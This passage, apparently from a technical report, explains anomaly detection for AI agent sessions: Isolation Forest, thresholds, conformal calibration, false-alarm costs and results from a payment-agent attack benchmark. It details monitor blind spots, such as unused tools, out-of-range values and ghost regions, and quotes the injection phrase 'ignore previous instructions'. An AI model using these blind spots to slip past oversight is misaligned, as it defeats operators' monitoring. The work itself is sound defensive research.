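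Suppose an attacker ran 200 nearly identical sessions among the 10,000 in the training data. If a tree used all 10,000, one cut might separate the whole group from the benign sessions, but isolating a single attack session would then take about c(200) = 9.8 more cuts. The total path of 10.8 cuts, compared with an expected c(10,000) = 17.6, gives a score of 0.65. A random sample of 256 sessions would contain about five of the attack sessions. The path would then be about 1 + c(5) = 3.6 cuts, compared with an expected c(256) = 10.2, and the score would rise to 0.79.

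Sampling reduces the number of attack sessions in a tree but not their share. If the attacker had run 3,000 of the 10,000 sessions, a sample of 256 would contain about 77 attack sessions, and the same arithmetic would give a score of only 0.55. Small samples therefore help little if the agent was already compromised for much of the training period.

Swamping is the opposite problem, in which benign sessions lie so close to a bad one that the cuts can't easily separate them. Suppose a hijacked session makes 20 calls a minute. Among 10,000 benign sessions, the slowest may make 6 calls a minute and the fastest 19, so the first cut has a 1/14, or 7%, chance of isolating the bad session. In a sample of a few hundred benign sessions, the range might be only 8 to 16. If the sample also includes the bad session, the chance rises to 4/12, or 33%.

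MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, also says in its documentation that small samples help detect dense groups of anomalies and anomalies close to normal points, but it tells users to experiment with the sample size.

### Combinations of ordinary values

Isolation Forest's main advantage over separate z-scores is that it can detect a session whose values are each ordinary but don't normally occur together. Suppose half of the support agent's past sessions handle live tickets, at about 12 calls a minute with results of about 2,000 characters. The other half belong to a nightly clean-up job that makes about 30 calls a minute and gets back 150 to 250 characters per call. A thief who copies full customer records at the speed of the clean-up job makes 30 calls a minute and gets back 2,000 characters per call. Each value has a robust z-score of about 0.7, far below the usual limit of 3.

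A tree whose sample includes this session can isolate it in two cuts. A first cut at 20 calls a minute leaves the session in the same branch as the clean-up jobs. Result lengths in that branch run from 150 to 2,000 characters, and any cut between 250 and 2,000 isolates the session. If the second cut uses result length, the probability that it falls in that range is 1,750/1,850, or about 95%.

Cortes illustrates the method with the same arrangement in *An Introduction to Isolation Forests*. He generates two clusters of 1,000 points each and adds one outlier that shares its first coordinate with one cluster and its second with the other. But he notes that the standard method produces "ghost" regions parallel to the clusters, which look normal even though they contain no data.

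The advantage therefore depends heavily on whether the training sample contains a session like the thief's. If no past session combined 30 calls a minute with long results, the clean-up branch contains only lengths from 150 to 250 characters, and every later cut on length falls in that range. The thief's session is then sorted like a clean-up job with slightly long results, and its path may be hardly shorter than a benign session's. A monitor trained only on clean sessions, as many operators would prefer, can miss the kind of combination that Isolation Forest was chosen to detect.

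An operator can reduce this risk by adding a feature that captures the relationship, such as characters received per minute. This would be about 24,000 for live tickets, at most 7,500 for the clean-up job and 60,000 for the thief. Even a plain z-score could detect the thief's rate, but the operator has to think of the combination in advance.

### Values beyond the training range

The same mechanism limits the method even with a single feature. Every cut lies between the lowest and highest training values, so a new session above that range falls on the same side of every cut as the training session with the highest value.

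Removing the 40 from the five earlier rates leaves 4, 5, 5 and 6. In a forest built on these four rates, a new session with 6 calls a minute has an average path of 1.5 and scores 0.62. Sessions with 40 or 4,000 calls a minute get the same score. The robust z-score, by contrast, is 1.3 for the session with 6 calls and 47 for the one with 40.

*Anomaly Detection Forest* (Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, 2020) describes a weakness in the original algorithm, which can't distinguish a benign session with a rare value from an attack with a far more extreme one when both end in the same leaf. This happens because the algorithm cuts the selected feature at a random value between its minimum and maximum, as scikit-learn's documentation confirms.

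If a new session has a higher call rate than the busiest training session but matches it in everything else, the two get exactly the same score. An operator who sets the revocation threshold above every training session's score to avoid false alarms will therefore never revoke the new session, however high its call rate.

The highest score such a session can get depends on how the training values are spread. If they are spread evenly over a range, isolating the highest of 256 takes about H(255), or 6.1, cuts on average, which gives a score of 0.66. If the busiest training sessions stand well apart from the rest, the path is shorter and the score is higher. A few extreme sessions in the training data therefore help detection, because they create short branches that later attacks fall into.

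The inventors of Isolation Forest claimed that it performs equally well with or without anomalies in the training data, according to Sternby and two colleagues at the telecoms company Ericsson. The Ericsson researchers thought it was less suited to training data without anomalies and designed an alternative, the Anomaly Detection Forest, which also places cuts outside the range of the training values. They compared the two methods on 14 public datasets, none of which involved AI agents, after removing all anomalies from the training portion.

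Sternby and colleagues' forest did better than Isolation Forest on most of the datasets. On a dataset of handwritten digits, for instance, its AUROC was 0.93, against 0.79 for Isolation Forest. But Isolation Forest did better on a breast cancer dataset, with 0.995 against 0.953. Sternby and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme values among the normal training cases, which produced the short branches Isolation Forest needed. They were testing their own algorithm, but the results fit how Isolation Forest works.

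A version of the same problem affects rare sessions even when they are in the training data. A sample of 256 from 10,000 sessions includes any given session 2.6% of the time, so a unique attack appears in two or three of the 100 trees on average. In the other trees, it follows the same path as the sampled sessions closest to the edge. The simplest remedy is to run a robust z-score on each feature alongside the forest, because a z-score keeps growing as a value moves further from the median.

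### Tools the agent has never called

A monitor may use the number of calls to each tool as features. If the support agent has access to an `export_customers` tool but has never called it, that count is zero in every training session. Its minimum and maximum are equal, so the trees cannot split on it. Sternby and colleagues confirm that the standard algorithm ignores such features. The first time a hijacked agent exports the customer list, the count changes from 0 to 1, but this change does not affect the session's anomaly score.

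Other features don't reliably make up for this. The number of distinct tools would rise from 3 to 4, but this feature is also constant if every past session used exactly three tools. The entropy of the tool mix does vary between sessions, and adding one export to the earlier session of 12 calls raises it from 1.5 to 1.78 bits, more than any session with three tools can reach. But because 1.78 is above the training range, every split on entropy sends the session the same way as the training session with the highest entropy.

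A tool the agent calls very rarely is almost as hard to monitor. If it appears in one training session out of 10,000, its count is constant in 97% of the samples. The trees can split on the count of a tool that appears in 1% of sessions, because about 92% of samples contain at least one of those sessions.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, also seem to suit the Ericsson design better. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, Sternby and colleagues ran both forests with and without 11 such features and measured average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds:

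| Method | Without the yes-or-no features | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 63% | 51% |
| Anomaly Detection Forest | 82% | 98% |

The results for Isolation Forest varied by 7 to 9 points between runs, so its apparent decline is uncertain, but it clearly didn't gain as the Anomaly Detection Forest did. Even the Anomaly Detection Forest needs care with unused tools, because it extends the range of an ordinary numerical feature by one standard deviation of the training data, and a count that is always zero has a standard deviation of zero. The operator would have to enter the tool as a yes-or-no feature instead of a count.

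For a support agent, a separate rule that needs no anomaly score is easier. The rule raises an alarm, or refuses the call, whenever the agent tries to use a tool that isn't on its list.

### Cuts that follow the axes

Each cut in the standard method uses one feature, so on a chart of two features all the cuts are vertical or horizontal. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) found in *Extended Isolation Forest* that this distorts the scores. They trained a forest on a round cloud of points centred on zero, where the score should depend only on the distance from the centre. Instead, bands of low scores appeared along both axes. A point near (4, 0) goes through many more cuts than one near (3, 3), although both are about four units from the centre.

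This happens because cuts concentrate where the data are, but each one also extends into areas without data. Many horizontal cuts fall near zero on the vertical axis and can extend through the empty area around (4, 0), which lengthens the paths there. Few horizontal or vertical cuts reach the area around (3, 3).

An agent session with one extreme feature can score lower than a session with several mildly unusual ones. For example, a hijacked session that differs only in how much data it reads might rank below a benign session in which a long ticket raised the call count, error rate and result length together.

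The distortion is worse with two clusters. Hariri and colleagues placed clusters at (0, 10) and (10, 0), and the bands crossed near (0, 0) and (10, 10). These crossings formed ghost clusters, where an anomaly would probably have passed as normal. The thief who copied records at the speed of the clean-up job was in a region like this.

Their solution, Extended Isolation Forest, makes cuts at random angles. The algorithm draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the data, and sends a session **x** down the first branch if (**x** − **p**) · **n** ≤ 0. To test it, they trained both methods on 2,000 normal points and then scored those along with 200 anomalies:

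| Synthetic data | AUROC, standard | AUROC, extended |
|---|---|---|
| One round cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 |
| Points along a wave | 0.809 | 0.924 |

The gain in precision was larger than these figures show. For the two clusters, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.303 to 0.997. But Hariri and colleagues chose these examples to expose the flaw, so the gain on real session data would probably be smaller. Sternby and colleagues saw similar bands in a shallow version of their own forest and found that the bands had little effect on its overall results.

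Angled cuts also have a drawback for tool-call features. The standard method doesn't depend on units because each cut uses only one feature, but an angled cut adds features together. If a session differs from **p** by 18 calls a minute and 1,000 characters, the character difference will almost always determine which branch the session takes, so an operator would have to rescale the features first, for example by dividing each by its usual spread. Hariri and colleagues allow for cuts that combine only some of the features, and they expect the standard method to work best in extreme cases where one feature has a far wider range than the others.

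A more recent variant, *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026), makes some split angles more likely than others, so that unusual values of a chosen feature become easier or harder to isolate. An operator could, for example, give retrievals across customers more weight than call rate, but choosing the weights requires some idea of which attacks to expect.

### What the contamination setting does

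In scikit-learn, the `contamination` setting controls the threshold. The operator chooses a proportion, and the software sets the threshold to flag that proportion of the data as outliers. The name is misleading, and the documentation defines the setting as the proportion of outliers in the data, which can suggest that the software estimates it.

scikit-learn's source code shows how. It builds the forest, scores all the training sessions, and places the threshold at the percentile that corresponds to the setting. With `contamination=0.05` and 10,000 training sessions, it flags the 500 most unusual ones. It flags 500 if all 10,000 are benign, and also if 1,000 of them are attacks. Changing the setting moves the threshold without altering the trees or the ranking.

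The model applies the same threshold to new sessions, so if they resemble the training sessions, about 5% will also exceed it. An operator who automatically revoked every session above the threshold would cut off about one benign session in 20, even if nobody attacked the agent.

The default `contamination` is `'auto'`, which sets the threshold at a score of 0.5. Before version 0.22 the default was 0.1, so upgrading the library could change how many sessions a monitor flagged. The fixed threshold doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. In the example with five rates, the sessions with 4 and 6 calls score 0.52 and 0.51 with the exact value of H(4). scikit-learn uses the logarithmic approximation, which is inaccurate for such a small sample and puts both scores just below 0.5. Whether these two ordinary sessions count as anomalies therefore depends on the approximation. With 256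 sessions the approximation is very close, but a score of 0.5 still only means that a session has an average path length.

The scikit-learn library negates the original paper's score, so `score_samples` returns −0.76 for a session that scores 0.76 in the paper, and lower values are more unusual. `decision_function` subtracts the threshold from that value, which makes anomalies negative. Code that revokes sessions with high values from either function would revoke the most ordinary ones.

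Operators who want to control the false-positive rate can ignore `contamination` and set their own threshold on a calibration set.

### Other methods and ready-made software

Local outlier factor is one of two other unsupervised methods often used as alternatives. It compares how crowded the area around a session is with how crowded it is around the session's nearest neighbours. It can therefore detect a session that is slightly apart from a very tight group, such as a clean-up job with 400 characters per result when all the others have 150 to 250. Because it uses distances, its score also keeps rising as a session moves away from the training data, but the operator has to put the features on comparable scales. Searching for neighbours among many stored sessions also takes more work than 800 comparisons.

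A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the training data and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. Attacks in the training data can push this boundary outwards. The SVM also needs features on comparable scales, and its settings determine how tightly the boundary fits the data.

Cortes lists the advantages of Isolation Forest over both: it is faster to fit, tolerates outliers in the training data, copes with several clusters, and needs neither a distance measure nor rescaling. He wrote one of the software packages for Isolation Forest, so he isn't a neutral judge. His comparison on satellite images used an untuned one-class SVM, although he argues that tuning wouldn't have closed the gap. The ghost regions in his other example also show that Isolation Forest can cope with several clusters and still score the space between them incorrectly.

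Some later methods combine isolation with distance. Cao and colleagues describe one called iNNE, which draws a sphere around each sampled point that extends to the point's nearest neighbour. A new point outside all the spheres gets the maximum score of 1. With features on comparable scales, an agent that suddenly made 4,000 calls a minute would therefore get the top score if no training session had come close to that rate.

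Operators who already collect agent records with OpenTelemetry may not need to write their own detector. OpenTelemetry's *Isolation Forest Processor* is a component for the Collector, the program that receives telemetry and passes it on. The processor learns from recent records and can score each new one, tag it as an anomaly or drop it, without any outside machine-learning service. It is in alpha, an early stage of development, for logs, metrics and traces.

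Dropping an anomalous record removes it from the pipeline but does not stop the agent, whose tool call may already have gone through. Investigators would also lose the evidence they need most, so tagging or scoring records is safer for monitoring agents. To get one score per session, an operator would probably have to combine the records of individual calls first. A separate system would have to revoke the credentials.

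## What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

If an operator lets Isolation Forest or any other scoring method revoke credentials, it will sometimes cut off a benign session. In the earlier example, 5% of the sessions were bad and 68% of the alarms were correct. Attacks on a working agent probably make up a much smaller share of sessions, so most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low.

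### Precision at a low base rate

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Bad sessions that the monitor flags make up a share *rb* of all sessions, and benign sessions that it flags make up *f*(1 − *b*). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose the support agent now handles 100,000 sessions a day and attackers have compromised 10 of them, a base rate of 0.01%. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor makes 9 correct revocations and about 1,000 wrong ones. The precision is 9/1,009, or 0.9%.

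An alarm raises the probability that a session is compromised from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. The session is still almost certainly benign, because compromised sessions are rare to begin with.

Half the revocations are correct when the two shares are equal, so that *rb* = *f*(1 − *b*). Solving for *f* gives 0.9 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about 0.009%. The monitor could then flag only one benign session in about 11,000. Other false-positive rates give these results, if recall stays at 90%:

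| False-positive rate | Wrong revocations per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

In practice, recall would decrease from the top of the table to the bottom, because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. Raising recall improves precision only slightly. Even a monitor that caught all 10 compromised sessions would have a precision of only 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

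The operator can't tell from the number of alarms whether an attack has taken place. Even if benign sessions trigger alarms independently of one another, the daily count of about 1,000 false alarms has a standard deviation of about 31, so nine more alarms wouldn't stand out.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to computer security. It began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

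His computer example was a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive, so the base rate is a fifth of the support agent's. If the detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% would be correct.

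Axelsson thought that even 50% false alarms would be too many for a human operator. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, factories and ships suggested that most people would have lost faith in the alarm at that rate. Automatic revocation removes this problem because it doesn't depend on an operator trusting the alarm, but each false alarm now interrupts a user's work.

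Axelsson also compared published test results with his requirement of 70% recall at 1 false alarm in 100,000 events. The anomaly detectors tested had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some methods that learned from the system calls of nine Unix programs did much better, and one nearly met the requirement. Those methods continued the work of Forrest and colleagues on programs with regular behaviour, so a narrow agent might also allow a low false-positive rate. Axelsson cautioned that the good results came from a single way of selecting the data.

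He also observed that in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, signature detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false-alarm rates didn't rise to match. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but left the ordinary traffic much the same. An operator who tests a monitor only on familiar tickets could likewise underestimate its false-positive rate.

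Ten years later, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why so few organisations used anomaly detectors despite a large body of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble known examples than at finding meaningful outliers. Errors also do much more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, where a bad suggestion does almost none. They pointed out that ordinary network traffic varies enormously and realistic test data are scarce. And when a detector flags unusual activity, an analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack.

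Sommer and Paxson wrote about network traffic, but most of their reasons also apply to agents. They recommended keeping a detector's scope narrow and studying what it detects, which is another reason to prefer a separate baseline for each agent and task.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve the same detailed analysis as true positives. If this analysis showed that 600 of the support agent's 1,000 daily false alarms came from one kind of scheduled job, a separate baseline for that job could remove most of them. The false-positive rate would fall to about 0.4%, but precision would still be only about 2%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using their monitor for failed agent runs to rank runs for human review, because its precision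 is low when failures are rare.

### Checking a session many times

The calculations so far score each session once. A monitor that can revoke a session before it ends has to score it repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the monitor checks each session 20 times and each check has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the checks are independent, a benign session passes all of them with probability 0.995^20, or 90.5%. The monitor therefore wrongly revokes 9.5% of benign sessions, or about 9,500 a day for the support agent.

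The checks on one session are unlikely to be independent. A session with a very long ticket, for example, may trigger false alarms in several windows. With 20 checks that each have a 0.5% false alarm rate, the share of sessions with at least one false alarm ranges from 0.5%, if the same sessions fail every check, to 10% (20 × 0.5%), if no session fails more than one.

An operator who doesn't know how false alarms from different checks are related can divide the target false-alarm rate by the number of checks, much as *agentnorm* divides its budget among detectors. With a target of 0.01% and 20 checks, each check is allowed 0.0005%, which is stricter than necessary when false alarms overlap.

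A better solution is to calibrate on whole sessions. The operator records the highest score each benign calibration session reaches over all its checks, and sets the threshold from those maximums. The monitor can then revoke a new session as soon as any score exceeds the threshold. The maximums already reflect the overlap between checks, so the operator doesn't have to estimate it. Long sessions will still account for more than their share of the false alarms, because they have more chances to reach a high score.

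### Setting a threshold from benign sessions

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, present a way to connect a threshold to a false-positive rate. As they point out, a raw score from Isolation Forest doesn't indicate how often a given threshold will flag normal cases. The `contamination` setting doesn't either. Conformal calibration instead compares a new session's score with the scores of *n* benign sessions in a calibration set:

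p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The result is a p-value, and the monitor revokes the session if that value is at or below the target false-positive rate. If four of 999 calibration sessions score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%.

The method works because a new benign session from the same source as the calibration sessions is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore lands in the top five with probability 5/1,000, and ties can only lower that probability. This limit on false positives holds for any scoring method, but a poor method catches few attacks.

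The monitor must score calibration sessions and new sessions with the same rule. If an operator retrains the forest every week, the old calibration scores no longer apply.

#### Exchangeability

The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration sessions and the new benign session is equally likely. This holds if sessions are drawn independently from an unchanging process. Real sessions often violate it, for example when a fault in the order database makes many sessions unusual on the same afternoon. A change of model can break the assumption completely, as Dubey's results showed.

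Operators can test the assumption by computing p-values for recent sessions known to be benign. About 10% should have a p-value of 0.1 or less, about 20% should have 0.2 or less, and so on. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) used this check on a particle physics benchmark. The p-values of ordinary background events were visibly unevenly distributed, because the events used for calibration differed from those in the region under study.

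For the support agent, the check would reveal a broad change, such as 300 of 1,000 benign sessions having p-values below 0.1. It is much less able to detect changes in the extreme scores that matter for revocation. On average, only 0.1 sessions in 1,000 benign ones should have a p-value of 0.01% or less, so seeing none doesn't show that p-values this small are still accurate.

If the mix of sessions changes but each kind of session still behaves as before, the operator can give more weight to the calibration sessions that resemble current ones. The physics paper used such weights to correct its calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that weighting can't correct for regions the calibration data don't cover. Weighting could help if long tickets became more common, but not if the agent received new tools.

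#### How many benign sessions it takes

With *n* calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), which occurs when the new session scores above all of them. To reach a target of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, *n* has to be at least 9,999. With only 5,000 calibration sessions, the smallest p-value is about 0.02%, so the monitor would never revoke a session.

With exactly 9,999 calibration sessions, a new session is revoked only if it scores higher than all of them. Isolation Forest scores stop rising once values leave the training range, so an extreme attack can tie with the highest calibration session. The tie gives it a p-value of 0.02%, and the session continues.

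The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) emphasises. An operator normally has one set, and its highest score may be unusually low by chance. The paper shows that if sessions are independent and scores don't tie, the actual false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *l* and *n* + 1 − *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1) times the target, rounded down.

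For 9,999 sessions and a target of 0.01%, *l* is 1, and the probability that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)^9,999. The operator therefore has a 37% chance of exceeding the target and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.03%. At a rate of 0.03%, the monitor would wrongly revoke 30 sessions a day instead of 10.

A larger calibration set narrows this spread. The standard deviation of the actual rate is about 32% of the target with 99,999 sessions, compared with 100% with 9,999. Bates and colleagues provide corrected p-values that are valid for the operator's own calibration set at a chosen confidence level. With 1,000 calibration sessions and 90% confidence, their correction raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.1% to 0.46%. By the same formula, a target of 0.01% would require about 46,000 benign sessions.

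#### Controlling the share of false alarms

An operator may care more about precision, the share of alarms that are real, than about the false-positive rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of *m* sessions from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*/*m* times the permitted share, and flags the first *k* sessions. Bates and colleagues proved that this works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues with the limit set at 20%, Isolation Forest found 99% of the anomalies in a set of Space Shuttle data, and 18% of its alarms were false.

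The procedure needs even more calibration data when attacks are rare. Suppose the support agent's operator allows up to half of all alarms to be false, and the agent handles 100,000 sessions a day. A p-value of 0.01% is then low enough to flag a session only if at least 20 sessions have it. With 9,999 calibration sessions, about 10 benign sessions a day would look more anomalous than all of them and get that p-value. If 9 attacks did too, the total would be 19, and the procedure would flag nothing. It also needs the whole day's p-values before it can decide, which is too late to stop an attack in progress. Versions that decide session by session exist, but they are more conservative.

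#### Adding up evidence during a session

A detector can also combine p-values over time. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total, called a conformal martingale, that starts at 1 and behaves like the winnings in a fair bet. One version multiplies the total by 0.5/√p after each check, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the total from 1 to 125.

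If the session is behaving as before, the probability that the total ever reaches a limit λ is at most 1/λ, however many checks there are. A limit of 100 therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1% for the whole session. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.009% would require a limit of about 11,000.

The simple version reacts slowly after a long normal period. Twenty p-values of 0.5 reduce the total to about 0.001, and it then takes eight p-values of 0.01 to pass 100, instead of three. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer a version that restarts the bet to address this. A more serious problem for agents is that the guarantee requires each p-value to remain valid given the earlier ones. Neighbouring windows of one session probably violate this requirement, since a long ticket can make several of them unusual. Hennhöfer and colleagues also call their own runs with a fixed calibration set illustrative,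 because the limit doesn't strictly apply to those runs.

### What a test with no false alarms proves

A monitor may flag no benign sessions during a trial. If its true false-positive rate is *f*, the probability of this over *n* independent benign sessions is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving for *f* gives about 3/*n*, the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and states it for samples of more than 30 patients.

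If the support agent's monitor flags none of 1,000 benign sessions, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 wrong revocations a day. The operator would need about 33,000 benign sessions without a false alarm to show that the rate is below the 0.009% needed for 50% precision. A trial of 50 runs, even with no false alarms, could only show that the rate is below about 6%. The clean result that *agentnorm* reported after its fix came from a test on tens of runs, so it is weak evidence for automatic revocation.

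The 5% in the earlier calibration example comes from the same calculation. Setting the threshold above all 9,999 calibration scores is equivalent to running a test with no false alarms, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/9,999, or 0.03%, on the false alarm rate. As with calibration, this limit applies only while new sessions resemble the tested ones.

### When revocation is worth its cost

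A precision of 50% is only a convenient benchmark. Whether a revocation is justified depends on what a mistake costs and what a correct decision saves. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong revocation, *H* the harm that a right one averts, and *q* the probability that the session is compromised. Revoking saves *qH* on average and costs (1 − *q*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the saving is larger, which happens when

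q > C / (C + H)

If a wrong revocation costs $50 in delays and staff time, and a right one averts $5,000 of harm, revoking a session is worthwhile when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. An operator could then be right to revoke a session that is 98% likely to be benign. If a right revocation averted only $500 of harm, the cut-off would be about 9%.

The rule applies to each session separately, so it isn't enough for average precision to exceed 1%. These invented figures show what four thresholds might do for the support agent on one day:

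| False-positive rate | Recall | Right revocations | Wrong revocations | Precision | Harm averted minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | −$5,000 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | $15,000 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 40% | 4 | 10 | 29% | $19,500 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, precision is above the cut-off and the monitor saves money, but it would save more at 0.1%. Moving from 0.1% to 0.5% catches one more attack, worth $5,000, and adds 400 wrong revocations, which cost $20,000. Only one of the 401 additional alarms is correct, which is well below the cut-off, but the overall precision does not show this because it averages across all alarms. The strictest threshold has the highest precision, but it misses three more attacks to avoid 90 wrong revocations.

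Both costs vary between sessions. Interrupting a payroll run on the last day of the month may cost far more than $50, while a support ticket can often wait an hour. *H* covers only the harm that revocation can still prevent, so it is smaller if the thief has already copied the data. The sum also treats each wrong revocation as a separate loss. If a model update makes the monitor revoke every session at once, the company loses the whole service, which could cost much more than the separate losses added together.

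*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for human intruders. Acting on every alarm is expensive because so few users are hackers, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms.

The system can wait for a second alarm before revoking a session. If alarms in the same session were independent, requiring two would reduce the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% and recall from 90% to 81%, and so raise precision to about 45%. The real gain would be smaller, because a benign session that looks unusual once is likely to look unusual again. Waiting also gives an attacker more time, which lowers *H*. A milder response than revocation could start at the first alarm, because its lower *C* lowers the cut-off.

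### Why the anomaly score can't be used as the probability

The cost rule requires the probability that a session is compromised. An Isolation Forest score of 0.76 doesn't provide that probability, because the score would be the same whether attackers compromised 10 sessions a day or none.

Converting a score into the probability that a session is compromised requires knowing the base rate and how much more common that score is among compromised sessions than among benign ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, if a score of 0.76 is 200 times as common among compromised sessions, the probability is about 2% and the operator should revoke the session. If it is 20 times as common, the probability is only 0.2% and the session should continue. The calibration set shows how common the score is among benign sessions, but not among compromised ones.

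A conformal p-value has the same limitation. A p-value of 0.01% means that at most one benign session in 10,000 would score so high, not that the session has a 99.99% chance of being compromised. On a day without attacks, about 10 of the support agent's sessions would still have a p-value this low.

A session with a higher anomaly score is not necessarily more likely to be an attack. If a legitimate quarter-end batch job scores 0.8 and an attacker stealing data slowly scores 0.6, an operator who revokes the highest-scoring sessions first will cut off the batch job before the attacker.

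The missing information has to come from sessions whose outcomes investigators have established. Simulated attacks can show how the monitor scores those attacks, but real attackers may behave differently, and a simulation can't reveal the base rate. Investigating real alarms is a more direct way to estimate precision, which is the share of alarms that turn out to be correct.

Estimating precision takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If investigators examine 100 randomly chosen alarms and find two compromised sessions, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which includes the 1% cut-off. If all 100 alarms are false, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 false alarms in a row.

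An operator who put the 3% into the cost rule as a precaution would revoke every flagged session, even after 100 false alarms and no correct ones. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that using upper 95% limits in later decisions can backfire in this way. It recommends starting from an explicit estimate based on all available information, then working with the full range of uncertainty. For a new monitor, this information could include what investigators found when they examined alarms from similar agents.

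## Experiments on recorded agent sessions

Researchers have run Isolation Forest on data from AI agents at least five times, with results ranging from worse than guessing to a recall of 97%. Much of the variation comes from what they counted as bad behaviour and which features they extracted. Most other experiments on recorded sessions used different methods, and many of those methods learn from labelled attacks, which an operator may not have.

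### Isolation Forest on attacked payment sessions

The test closest to the monitor described so far is AgentCommerceBench, a benchmark of 15 attack scenarios from the payment company Gordon AI. The results appear in Gordon's *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, the model card (a public description) of a detector that the company built itself. Gordon's agents mainly make two kinds of calls: one looks up vendors in a catalogue, and the other authorises a payment. The attacks fall into three layers:

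- Layer 1 consists of planted text, such as "ignore previous instructions" or an encoded command.
- Layer 2 consists of calls that each look legitimate but form a suspicious sequence. In one scenario, the agent looks up 15 vendors and then pays 50 cents to an attacker's wallet.
- Layer 3 consists of breaches of Gordon's payment policy, presumably payments of the wrong size or category.

Gordon's own detector uses 20 features. Eighteen of them cover counts, amounts, timing and vendors, and the other two flag suspicious text. In the vendor sweep, the ratio of lookups to payments reaches 15, compared with about 1 in clean sessions.

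The card summarises each detector's performance with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Detector | Recall, layer 1 | Recall, layer 2 | Recall, layer 3 | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |
| Isolation Forest | 20% | 57% | 100% | 0% | 0.57 |
| Language-model text filter | 100% | 86% | 100% | 46% | 0.53 |
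| Gordon's random forest | 60% | 57% | 100% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Gordon's full pipeline | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0.93 |

If Isolation Forest used the same 20 features and trained on clean sessions, both text flags were probably zero in every training session. The trees would then not have used them, which would explain the method's weakness on layer 1. The keyword filter has the opposite strengths, so an operator could run the two together with little overhead.

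The sample is very small. Gordon doesn't give the size of each layer, but Isolation Forest's percentages are consistent with catching one of five scenarios in layer 1, four of seven in layer 2 and all three in layer 3. Its overall recall would then be 8 of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 79%. With only three attacks in layer 3, a detector with a true recall of 29% would still get a perfect score there about once in 40 tries.

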